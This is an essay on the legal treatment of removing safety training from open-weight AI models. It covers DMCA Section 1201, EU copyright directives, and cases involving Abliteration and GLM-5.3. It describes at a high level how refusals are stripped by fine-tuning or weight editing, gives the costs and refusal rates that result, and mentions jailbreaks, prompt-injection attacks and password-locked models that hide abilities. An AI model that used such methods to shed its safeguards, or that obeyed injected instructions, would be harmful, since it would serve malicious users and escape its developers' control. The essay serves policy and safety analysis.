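# Legal treatment of research that removes safeguards from openly released AI models

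## How safeguards are removed from open models, and the four acts a law could address

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training. They can then publish the method, share software that carries it out, or distribute the altered model. Hobbyists, criminals, companies and safety researchers all do some of this.

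The legal rules that might apply were mostly developed for other problems. They include the US ban on breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, its exemptions, protections for people who test software for security flaws, and developers' licenses for their models. How well each rule fits depends on where a model's refusals are located, what a developer can still do once the model file is public, and which of several different activities the rule would cover.

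### Where the refusals are

A language model is a very large set of numbers that software uses to calculate a reply to the user's text. Training sets these numbers. In the first and longest stage, the developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities. In a later stage, called safety training, the developer uses examples and feedback to make the model decline requests such as one for a bomb recipe. Safety training changes the same numbers that give the model its other abilities. It does not add a password check or a separate program that inspects requests before they reach the model.

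A hosted model, which users can reach only through its operator's service and account system, is trained similarly but has several additional safeguards. The operators of ChatGPT and Claude can screen requests and replies with separate filters, limit what users may send, and suspend accounts, and they do not release the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter too, but it runs on the user's machine, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable.

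A user can remove a model's refusals by training it further or by editing its weights directly. Both methods work on a private copy and require no key or cooperation from the developer. Whether the user needs legal permission depends on copyright and the license. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user words a request cleverly enough to get past a model's training. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the provider may be able to patch a jailbreak, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and is carried over to every copy.

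Removing safeguards is also cheap and reduces the model's ability very little. The best recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that its safeguards were easy to get around. As part of the test, the researchers altered the model's weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the analysis, puts the cost at roughly $4,400 of computing, or about $1,200 for a team that had done it before. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions.

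As Vonk rightly says, Anthropic's warning also suits its business, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the cost figure is consistent with earlier work. Sokhansanj cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the protections from a large open model for less than $200. Sokhansanj also put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Modified models may therefore still refuse some unsafe requests, but not often enough for anyone to rely on those refusals.

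### What a developer can do after release

A developer has very little control over how people use an open model once they have downloaded it. The user holds the whole file and can run it without an internet connection, so there is no account to close. The developer also cannot see what users ask. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, makes this last point about open-weight models generally.

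The developer also cannot patch copies already in circulation. A browser maker can fix a security flaw with an update that most users soon receive, but if Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were harder to remove, the old file would still work for everyone who had kept it. The new safeguards might not be much harder to remove, either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rates the techniques for making open-weight models safer as immature, though it cites some evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data holds up better than later fixes. Z.ai says it withheld the weights for two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3 so that it could finish safety evaluation and hardening. According to Vonk, modified versions were online within days of the release.

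A recall fails for a related reason. Most modified models circulate through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which can delete a page but not the copies people have already downloaded. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study from 10a Labs, traced what happens after someone posts a modified model. Other users compress it into formats that run on ordinary computers and post the results under their own accounts, on average 2.4 times for each original. One account that had posted 936 of these repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data were collected, and the study reports that downstream copies persist. It also found that three accounts produced 52 percent of all the repackaged versions. Action against those accounts would affect more of the supply than action against the thousand or so people who make the originals,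 but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Businesses routinely fine-tune models to adapt them to their own work. A company that trains an open-weight model on its customer-service records might make it refuse less without intending to or noticing. A law that prohibited weakening a model's safeguards, without requiring intent, would cover this company as well as someone who set out to build a malware assistant.

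### Four acts

"Removing safeguards" is a loose name for several activities, and a statute could reach any one of them without the others:

1. altering a model privately, on one's own copy;
2. publishing a paper that explains how to do it;
3. releasing working code that does it;
4. releasing a modified model, or selling access to one.

Private alteration leaves no public trace, and most safety research on the subject begins with it. Researchers do it mainly to measure what an open-weight model could do in the wrong hands, because testing the model as released would show only how it behaves until somebody changes it. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is an assessment of this kind. Other researchers alter models to learn how refusal works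 inside them, or to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altered models also help in catching bad actors and in cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible attacks.

A paper gives readers knowledge that they still need skill to apply, and code can supply much of that skill. Garcia and colleagues write that until late 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of the models' internals. A free tool then automated the job. People posted about 89 newly modified models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

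The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounts for a little over half of the new models, and the remaining 155 or so a month, apparently made by other methods, are still well above the old rate. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them. But other causes probably contributed, such as the arrival of better models to modify.

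Evidence in the same study suggests that wide use of modified models depends more on the release of finished models than on code, which may mostly affect how many people make such models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend modified models. They classed a quarter of these as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the automated tool existed, and the growth coincided with the spread of ready-packaged copies that a programmer could install with one command. The classification is the weak point in this evidence, because the researchers had an AI model sort the projects and did not check its decisions against human judgment.

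### Abliteration's launch

The list groups releasing a file with selling access to a model because both make a modified model available to people who could not or would not make one. They differ in other respects, as the company Abliteration illustrates. It was founded in Palo Alto in 2025 and is named after a slang term for editing refusals out of a model's weights. On 31 August 2026 it launched a commercial model made this way from GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about three days if Z.ai's account of its timetable is correct.

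The company advertised the model for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that other models decline. (Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.) Its website, under the title *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as red teams, trust-and-safety departments, producers of synthetic training data, machine-learning researchers, and defense and government contractors. A spokesperson told Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that the company's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot make images or video. Customers decide any further limits by writing rules for a filter, sold with the model, that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request.

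Reactions were mostly hostile. Wright called it reckless to respond to over-cautious models by removing safeguards altogether, but granted that over-caution is a real problem. In June, many of Anthropic's customers had complained that a new model was refusing harmless questions about security and biology. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, described a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies reselling well-known models with the refusals removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The federal government's new pre-release checks are voluntary, and open models are exempt from them. Still, there was little sign of damage in the first weeks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly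 attributed a serious attack to the model. But that covers only five or six weeks, and an investigator who finds an attack may be unable to tell which model was used.

Critics tended to overlook that Abliteration sells a hosted model. It runs the altered weights on computers it controls, and customers reach them through accounts. It could therefore cut off a customer, add a safeguard, or withdraw the model, which Z.ai can no longer do. It is less clear whether Abliteration would notice misuse, because it advertises that it retains no customer data by default. A free upload offers none of these controls. But an upload of GLM-5.3 is of limited use to most people, since the model needs data-center hardware, which Abliteration supplies. For a model of this size, selling access may reach more users than giving away the file would, though it is also easier to stop.

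The two can also overlap. Garcia and colleagues describe another company that commissioned a modified model for its paid service. The model's weights were also public, and volunteers made 73 repackaged versions of them.

### How many modified models are public

Sokhansanj, who made the most fully documented count of downloads, searched Hugging Face for models with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions, and discarded everything that was not a text-generating language model. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total. For comparison, a single popular unmodified model had 38.4 million.

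The total omits 837 repositories without download figures, but in other respects it is likely to overstate the number of people involved. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time, and Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably added some models whose refusals nobody had altered.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures: 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is about 179 million downloads in total, four times Sokhansanj's figure. Part of the gap must come from method. Lin and colleagues trained a program to recognize modified models from their relations to other models, so they could find ones whose names don't indicate any modification. A few very popular models also raise the average. The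 tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten alone account for at least 25 million. It seems safe to say only that downloads had reached the tens of millions by 2025.

For 2026 there are counts of models but no comparable total of downloads. Garcia and colleagues searched with a longer list of terms, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and used an AI model to sort the results. They found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged versions posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. Simple counts by label are lower. NPR reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the label "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number under that and two similar labels at more than 6,500 in July, and reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed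 for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. These figures cannot be read as a series because each uses a different definition, but they all indicate that the number has grown severalfold in two years. They cover only Hugging Face and cannot include models that people alter and keep private.

Anthropic and Abliteration made much the same change to the same model within a few weeks of each other. Anthropic used its copy to measure a danger and published the measurements, while Abliteration put its copy on sale. A ban on altering the model would cover both. A ban on supplying modified models would exempt Anthropic's test, but it would also exempt anyone who publishes code that lets many other people make their own. One argument for treating all four acts alike is that anyone who has altered a model in private can upload it a minute later, after which no one can recall it. The argument against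 is that the acts differ in how many people they reach, how far they can be undone, and what the public would lose if they stopped.

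## Whether safety training counts as a digital lock

The best-known US law against defeating technical protections is Section 1201 of the copyright statute. Congress added it in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to deter digital piracy, and film studios have used it against people who break DVD encryption. If safety training legally counted as the same kind of lock, a researcher who altered a downloaded model could break the law without publishing anything. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

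Safety training is probably not a digital lock, because it does not control access to anything that copyright protects. But no US court appears to have ruled on the question for an open-weight model, and the answer is less clear for refusals that stop a model from reciting copyrighted text.

### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 distinguishes access controls from other measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, as a federal judge in Massachusetts explained in a suit by record companies against the AI music company Suno (Saylor, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*). Section 1201(a) covers access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, and forbids both circumventing them and supplying tools to do so. Section 1201(b) covers the other measures, which usually prevent copying, and forbids only supplying the tools. Someone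 who gets past a copy control in private therefore does not violate Section 1201, though any copying that follows may be ordinary infringement.

Private alteration of a model, the first of the four acts, can therefore violate only Section 1201(a). A plaintiff would have to show that the researcher circumvented a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. By definition, circumvention also requires that the researcher acted without the copyright owner's authority.

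Most disputes depend on two definitions in Section 1201(a)(3). A measure "effectively controls access" if in its ordinary operation it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can access the work. A password is the simplest example. To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority. A weak measure can still qualify, because "effectively" refers to how the measure functions. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York court rejected the argument that breaking DVD encryption was excusable because the encryption was weak.

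A request does not count as a digital lock, however. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI violated Section 1201 by ignoring these files. Another federal judge, Stein (2025), dismissed that claim in *Opinion & Order* and compared the files to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A program can read the pages without supplying anything, and ignoring the file's request does not disable a measure.

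Safety training makes a model decline some requests, so it restricts use in a way that a sign does not. It also differs from a password check, because the user cannot satisfy it by entering a code.

### The Copyright Office's analysis

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the most detailed official discussion of AI safeguards under these definitions, among the reasons for turning down researchers who had asked for an exemption. In it, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, sorted safeguards into three kinds: separate filters that check requests or replies, system prompts (hidden instructions that an operator adds to the user's text), and alignment training, which includes safety training.

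The Register concluded that none of these requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment before reaching the system or its replies. A "near infinite variety" of prompts will pass the filters and produce an answer. The Register also doubted that jailbreaking is circumvention. A cleverly worded prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but nothing in the record suggested that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

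The Register devoted one paragraph to fine-tuning, writing that a claim based on it "would encounter several challenges". At a minimum, earlier safety training is unlikely to be an effective control, both for the reasons already given and because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken it. The evidence for this accidental weakening was the 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues.

One argument is that safety training cannot be an access control because it can be undone by accident. This is weaker than the other arguments, since a fragile measure can still function as an access control. But the ban on circumvention does not require intent, so if safety training were an access control, a company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals might also be liable. Congress is unlikely to have meant a law against piracy to cover that company.

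A court may find this analysis persuasive, but it does not have to follow it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision on exemptions, adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). But the resulting rule grants exemptions and does not redefine access controls.

The record also concerned hosted models. The researchers had complained about account bans and limits on use, which do not arise when people run a model themselves. They cited work on open models such as Meta's Llama 2 but identified no case in which the law had hindered it. According to one of their sources, independent testing had focused on Meta's models because researchers could run them locally without losing an account. The Register recognized that safeguards against harmful output might matter beyond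 hosted systems, but found too little evidence on this and analyzed only hosted ones.

### What copyright protects in a model

For an open-weight model, the work that safety training supposedly locks would presumably be the weights. The Register noted that nobody has conclusively decided whether copyright covers a generative AI model. The argument against coverage is that copyright protects human expression, whereas an automated process calculates the weights and no person chooses the individual numbers. Others can respond that people select the data and design the training, and that the copyright statute protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. That definition fits the software that runs a model better than it fits the weights. A model release usually also includes some ordinary code and documentation that copyright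 does protect, but safety training does not restrict access to those.

Whether model weights are copyrightable could decide a case by itself. Google sued SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. Its claim relied on SearchGuard, a system meant to keep automated visitors out. In July 2026 a federal court in California permanently dismissed the part of the claim about results that contain no copyrighted content. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* quotes the court's reason, which is that those results contain no protected work to which SearchGuard could control access. If weights are not copyrightable, then even if a developer's lock is effective, a claim based on it would fail for the same reason.

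The Register also questioned whether users of a hosted model ever access the model itself, since other programs may sit in between. Anyone who downloads open weights certainly does, but that helps the developer very little, because the developer released the complete file for download and the user has it before the model refuses anything.

A developer might reply that safety training guards the answers the model withholds. Those answers do not exist until the model generates them, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Much of a dangerous answer would also consist of facts and methods, which copyright does not protect. Two organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs made a related point to the Register, arguing that getting past a model's guardrails does not change a user's access to the underlying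 copyrighted work. They opposed the exemption and so had an interest in arguing that it was unnecessary, but the Register agreed that the evidence about which works the researchers were accessing was limited.

### Whether the model is open by another route

Even if a court treated the weights as a copyrighted work, the developer would have to show that safety training controls access to them. The main obstacle is a case about printers. Lexmark's printers ran an authentication check on each toner cartridge so that only Lexmark's own would work. A company called Static Control sold chips that passed the check, and Lexmark sued, arguing that the check controlled access to the copyrighted software in the printer.

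In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory without passing the check. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front, and added that a lock does not control access to a house once the buyer has the key.

Other appeals courts have used the same reasoning. Saylor describes a 2020 Fifth Circuit case about drilling-data software whose interface worked only when the user plugged in a hardware key. Other programs could open the same database without the key, so the court held that the key did not effectively control access. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered Blizzard's system for keeping automated players out of its online game, World of Warcraft. The game's code and its individual images and sounds were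 already on the buyer's computer, so the system did not control access to them.

An open-weight model is much like the printer software, because its user can open the file in any compatible program, copy it, inspect every weight and run it. Refusals appear only once the model is running, in some of its replies. Some developers also publish a version from before safety training, which a user who wants a model without those refusals can download.

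Developers could find some support in the DVD cases. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), VidAngel, which bought discs and decrypted them with another firm's software, argued that the encryption was not an access control because it could have watched the films on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because a measure can control access even though it lets many people through by the approved route. A developer could argue that safety training likewise controls access, even though the model answers most questions and refuses a few. But published weights, unlike the data on an encrypted disc, can be read or run without decryption.

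Another holding in *MDY* might favor developers. The Ninth Circuit found that Blizzard's system did control access to the game's live world, the changing scenes and sounds a player experiences while connected to the company's server. A developer could argue that a model's withheld answers are also produced only as the software runs. But Blizzard controlled the server, and the live world displayed Blizzard's own artistic work. An open-weight model runs on the user's machine, without the developer's participation.

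### Wider readings in recent cases

Some courts have read "access control" more broadly since the Register's analysis, mostly in disputes about data for AI systems. Reddit also sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over snippets of Reddit posts taken from Google's results. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court allowed most of the DMCA claims to proceed. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any human visitor can read. The court answered that a measure may distinguish between visitors, as a facial-recognition lock might open a door only for residents.

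The California court also took a broad view of circumvention. In November 2026 it dismissed the rest of Google's suit and gave the company until the end of that month to amend. But according to Novaknown, the court accepted that disguising automated browsers, rotating internet addresses and solving CAPTCHA puzzles count as circumvention. The Register's 2024 view that rotating addresses to avoid a usage limit probably did not count is therefore no longer a safe guide to what a court will do.

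This reasoning might extend to AI safeguards. If a measure that sorts humans from machines can count as a digital lock, perhaps one that sorts acceptable requests from harmful ones can too, even if it lets many harmless prompts through. This argument has some force for a hosted model behind a filter, but much less for an open-weight model. SearchGuard requires visitors to pass a test before they can reach a page on Google's computers. A user of an open-weight model already has the file, and safety training sets no test that an authorized user could pass to get a refused answer.

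A developer could design a safeguard that is closer to a lock than ordinary safety training is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained experimental models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. If a developer released such a model and gave the password only to approved laboratories, users would need to apply information with the developer's authority to reach the ability, which would meet more of the statutory definition. A court would still have to decide whether an ability, as opposed to the file that produces it, is a copyrighted work, and it seems doubtful that it is.

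Several other suits concern YouTube, which uses a changing cipher to hide the addresses of its media files. Anyone can watch the videos for free, so the defendants call the cipher a copy control, which people may lawfully circumvent in private. The owners of the music and videos call it an access control. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes the owners' argument that a single measure can be both.

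Judges have generally let these claims go forward without deciding whether YouTube's cipher is an access control. Saylor allowed the claim against Suno in August 2026 because YouTube's own player may have to get through the cipher to find the file. *Udio will continue to face DMCA claim over YouTube scraping* (MLex, 2026) reports that the judge in a similar suit against Udio, another AI music company, wanted more evidence about how the system works. *Friday's Endnotes* (Copyhype, 2026) describes a dispute over clips used in reaction videos, in which a magistrate judge found it sufficient that the plaintiff had alleged an access control. An appeal by Yout, a site for downloading YouTube videos, has raised the same issue (Van der Sar, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, 2025).

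If the video owners win, some measures that look like copy controls will gain the stronger protection of Section 1201(a), but safety training would still not be an access control. YouTube's player arguably has to decode something before it can fetch the file, whereas software that runs an open-weight model reads the weights directly and has already read them by the time the model refuses a request.

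### Circumvention and permission

Circumvention is the easiest element to establish when someone changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning or editing can remove or impair the model's tendency to refuse, while a jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged. Stein's opinion requires an affirmative act that disables or voids a measure, and deliberately removing safeguards would qualify if safety training were the right kind of measure.

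A lawsuit about a hosted product nearly led a court to consider adversarial prompts. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. The complaint accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, meaning inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions, and included a claim under the DMCA. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit that October, after Doximity, another company it was suing, had bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The court therefore never decided the DMCA claim. OpenEvidence also settled a related suit against Veracity Health. Its suit against Doximity was still in dispute in late November 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

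Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would have had little bearing on open weights, because its claim concerned a rival's attempts to extract confidential material from a computer system that OpenEvidence controlled. A person who changes a downloaded model does not enter anyone else's system.

The final element is the lack of the owner's permission. Many open-weight models carry the MIT or Apache license, both of which allow modification. A person who alters weights under such a license has the owner's permission, so the alteration is not circumvention under the statute, even if safety training is an access control. This may be the simplest defense for those models.

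The defense is uncertain for licenses that allow modification but forbid removing safeguards. *VidAngel* suggests that permission to use a work does not include permission to get around its protection. But breaking a condition of use is not automatically circumvention. Saylor cites a New York case in which a company entered a competitor's website with someone else's password. The court found no violation because the company, though it had no permission to use the password, had gone through the password check in the normal way. Similarly, a forbidden change to a model might breach the license, whether or not the license is enforceable as a contract, without making safety training an access control.

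### The link to infringement

Courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain argued that a universal remote that worked with its garage-door openers got around a control on the openers' software. The Federal Circuit ruled against Chamberlain. It read Section 1201 to cover only access reasonably related to the rights copyright protects, and found that homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought.

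The Ninth Circuit rejected this requirement in *MDY*. It read Section 1201(a) as creating a separate right against circumvention, which a copyright owner can enforce even if no one infringes the copyright. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court in Reddit's suit declined to choose between these positions, because it found a sufficient link to infringement.

Most private safety research would be in a strong position under *Chamberlain*, because a researcher who has permission to modify a model and measures how the modified version behaves is not obviously infringing copyright. The Register thought comparable research on hosted models would probably be fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the absence of infringement would not defeat a circumvention claim. Researchers there depend more on the argument that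 safety training is not an access control, which is another reason the Register's analysis and *Lexmark* are important.

### Refusals that protect copyrighted text

Some refusals are meant to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted text, whereas the argument so far assumes that safety training keeps users from harmful information. Language models can memorize parts of their training text, and Stein's opinion recounts Ziff Davis's allegation that a suitable prompt can make a model repeat long passages word for word. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the Copyright Office has emphasized the value of safeguards against such output. Developers therefore have a legal reason to train models not to recite song lyrics or novels, and a user who removes a model's refusals in general may remove these too.

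A refusal to reproduce a memorized novel does involve a copyrighted work, though the work belongs to the novelist or publisher and not to the developer. Treating the refusal as an access control also has some official support. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the Register must consult, agreed with most of the 2024 analysis but disagreed about system prompts. It argued that when a developer has trained a model not to reveal its system prompt, a jailbreak that extracts the prompt is circumvention. The Register rejected this argument on the evidence presented. The argument would apply even more naturally to a memorized novel, because the novel is an existing work that the refusal keeps from the user.

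Many of these claims would fail because they require the copyright owner's authority. A developer that copied books without permission cannot easily claim to guard them on the authors' behalf. In Google's suit in California, the court held that neither Google's privacy policy nor its license from Reddit showed that the content's owners had authorized SearchGuard. In Reddit's own suit, which included more detail about the agreements, the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorized Google's use of SearchGuard. It held that broad permission to control access is enough, even if the owner did not approve the particular measure. A developer that licensed a publisher's catalog and promised to prevent copying would have a much better claim than one that scraped it.

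Section 1201(b) fits these refusals better. It covers a measure that in its ordinary operation "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, even if the measure uses no password or key. A trained refusal to reproduce a novel limits reproduction, at least for people who do not know how to get around it. The SearchGuard ruling supports this distinction. The court dismissed Reddit's claim under Section 1201(b) because SearchGuard blocks access to content but does not limit what people do once they have it. A trained refusal does the reverse, since it leaves the weights accessible but limits what people can copy out of them.

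Section 1201(b) does not prohibit the act of circumvention, so it does not make private alteration unlawful. A researcher could remove the refusal and test how much text the model has memorized without violating that section. Copying the text could still infringe the publisher's copyright, subject to fair use. Someone who supplied software for removing such refusals would face more legal risk, particularly if the software had little other purpose.

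### European law

European law would treat this example differently. Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to prohibit the circumvention of effective technological measures, including both access controls and copy controls. Getting past a copy control in private can therefore be unlawful in Europe even when Section 1201 would permit the same act in the United States. If a publisher had arranged for a developer to train a model not to reproduce the publisher's books, removing that safeguard might violate Article 6 even if the user never released the altered model.

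For other refusals, the European rule is narrower than the American one. It applies only to people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing a measure, so the company that weakened a model by accident would probably not be liable. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 6 protects only measures that prevent acts requiring the copyright holder's permission. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon does not prevent such an act. In effect, European law requires a link to copyright infringement, while American courts disagree about whether one is needed.

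If model weights count as a computer program, which is as unsettled in Europe as in the United States, a separate 2009 directive on software applies. Its rule on technical protections covers people who circulate, or hold for commercial purposes, a means whose only intended purpose is to remove or get around the protection. The rule does not prohibit private circumvention. But the directive also gives the owner of a program control over alterations to it, subject to exceptions, so a user who changed a model without a license to do so might infringe copyright directly.

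The Court of Justice considered the limits of that protection in *Sony v. Datel* (2024). Datel sold software that let players of a racing game on Sony's PlayStation Portable escape restrictions, such as a limit on how often they could use a speed boost. The software did not change the game's code, only values that the game had placed in the console's working memory. The Court held that the directive does not protect the content of such variable data, as long as it does not allow anyone to reproduce the program or create it later.

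*Datel* did not concern circumvention, and people who alter models can rely on it only up to a point. Suppressing refusals by changing temporary values while the model runs looks quite similar to what Datel's software did. Editing the weights does not, because they are a permanent part of what the developer distributes, and anyone who has them can reproduce the model. However, the Court also stressed that the directive protects a program's source code and object code, not its functions. Weights are not obviously either kind of code, so a court that followed this reasoning might conclude that they are not a protected program.

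## Bans on distributing circumvention tools

Three of the four acts supply other people with an explanation, working code or an altered model. Section 1201 has separate rules on supply, which can apply even where private circumvention is lawful. Safety training is probably not a protected measure, in which case these rules do not cover safeguard removal. But a legislature that wanted to restrict safeguard removal could easily borrow their wording, and their history shows that a ban on tools can discourage research even without a conviction.

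### Why Congress banned the tools separately

A supplier of circumvention tools can equip thousands of people who lack the skill to break a digital lock themselves, while a person who breaks one at home affects a single copy. The supplier also normally has to work in public to reach users, whereas circumvention at home usually goes undetected. *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, compares suppliers to people who aid and abet a break-in.

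According to *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, part of a legal treatise, Congress banned only the tools for bypassing copy controls, not the act of bypassing them, because it also wanted people who had lawfully acquired a work to keep their fair-use rights. Judge Ronald Whyte described the same distinction in a 2002 order reproduced by Digital Law Online, and concluded that the ban covers even tools that some buyers would use lawfully. Someone entitled to make a fair-use copy may therefore have to write the necessary software themselves, because nobody else is allowed to supply it.

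A similar rule for AI would favor well-staffed laboratories. Anthropic's researchers could alter GLM-5.3 with their own code, while a graduate student who needed someone else's code would have no lawful source for it.

The ban covers anyone who "manufactures" a tool. Read literally, that includes even a researcher who writes a program and never shares it. Congress added narrow exceptions that let some researchers develop tools for their own work, which suggests it thought the ban would otherwise cover them.

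### The three tests

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, which reproduces the statute, lists the forbidden dealings: no one may "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a circumvention technology, product, service, device or component. Section 1201(a)(2), on access controls, and Section 1201(b)(1), on copy controls, use the same three tests, and a tool that meets any one of them is illegal:

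1. **Design:** its maker primarily designed or produced it for circumvention.
2. **Commercial use:** it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than circumvention.
3. **Marketing:** the supplier markets it for circumvention, or knows that a partner does.

The House committee that reported the bill said it was aiming at "black boxes" and wanted legitimate multipurpose devices to stay on sale. A laptop can run decryption software, but nobody designs or sells laptops mainly for that. Giving a tool away is no defense, because a free download is still an offer to the public. A plaintiff in a civil case also doesn't have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to infringe copyright.

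### Penalties

Anyone injured by a violation can sue, which may include the maker of a protection system as well as the owner of the protected work. The plaintiff can claim either actual damages plus the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service. If a court counted every download as a separate device, a program with 1,000 downloads would cost its developer between $200,000 and $2.5 million. A court can triple the award against someone who violates the section again within three years of losing an earlier case.

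Courts can also order a supplier to stop and have the product impounded or destroyed, but they may not impose a prior restraint on speech protected by the First Amendment. If a supplier proves that it had no reason to know it was breaking the law, the court may reduce or cancel the damages. The court must cancel them if a nonprofit educational institution proves the same. A university could therefore avoid damages, while its researcher, if sued individually over the same program, would depend on the judge's discretion.

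Criminal liability is narrower because a prosecutor must show that the defendant acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offense is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both figures double for later offenses. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt, but the exemption does not mention their employees.

The financial requirement protects most people who post free code, though even small sums may satisfy it. In the litigation over Edward Felten's research on music watermarks, his lawyer argued that an invited article for *Scientific American* could expose Felten to prosecution because the magazine pays its authors.

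### A paper, a code repository and a modified model

If a court did treat safety training as a protected measure, a paper explaining how to remove it would be the hardest of the three to bring within the ban, since an explanation is not obviously a technology, product or service. In a brief in Felten's case, the Department of Justice (2001) read the ban narrowly, arguing that a program capable of circumvention is not "primarily designed" for it if its author aims to study and strengthen protections. Otherwise, it reasoned, every program that could circumvent a protection would count as designed to do so, and the word "primarily" would have no effect.

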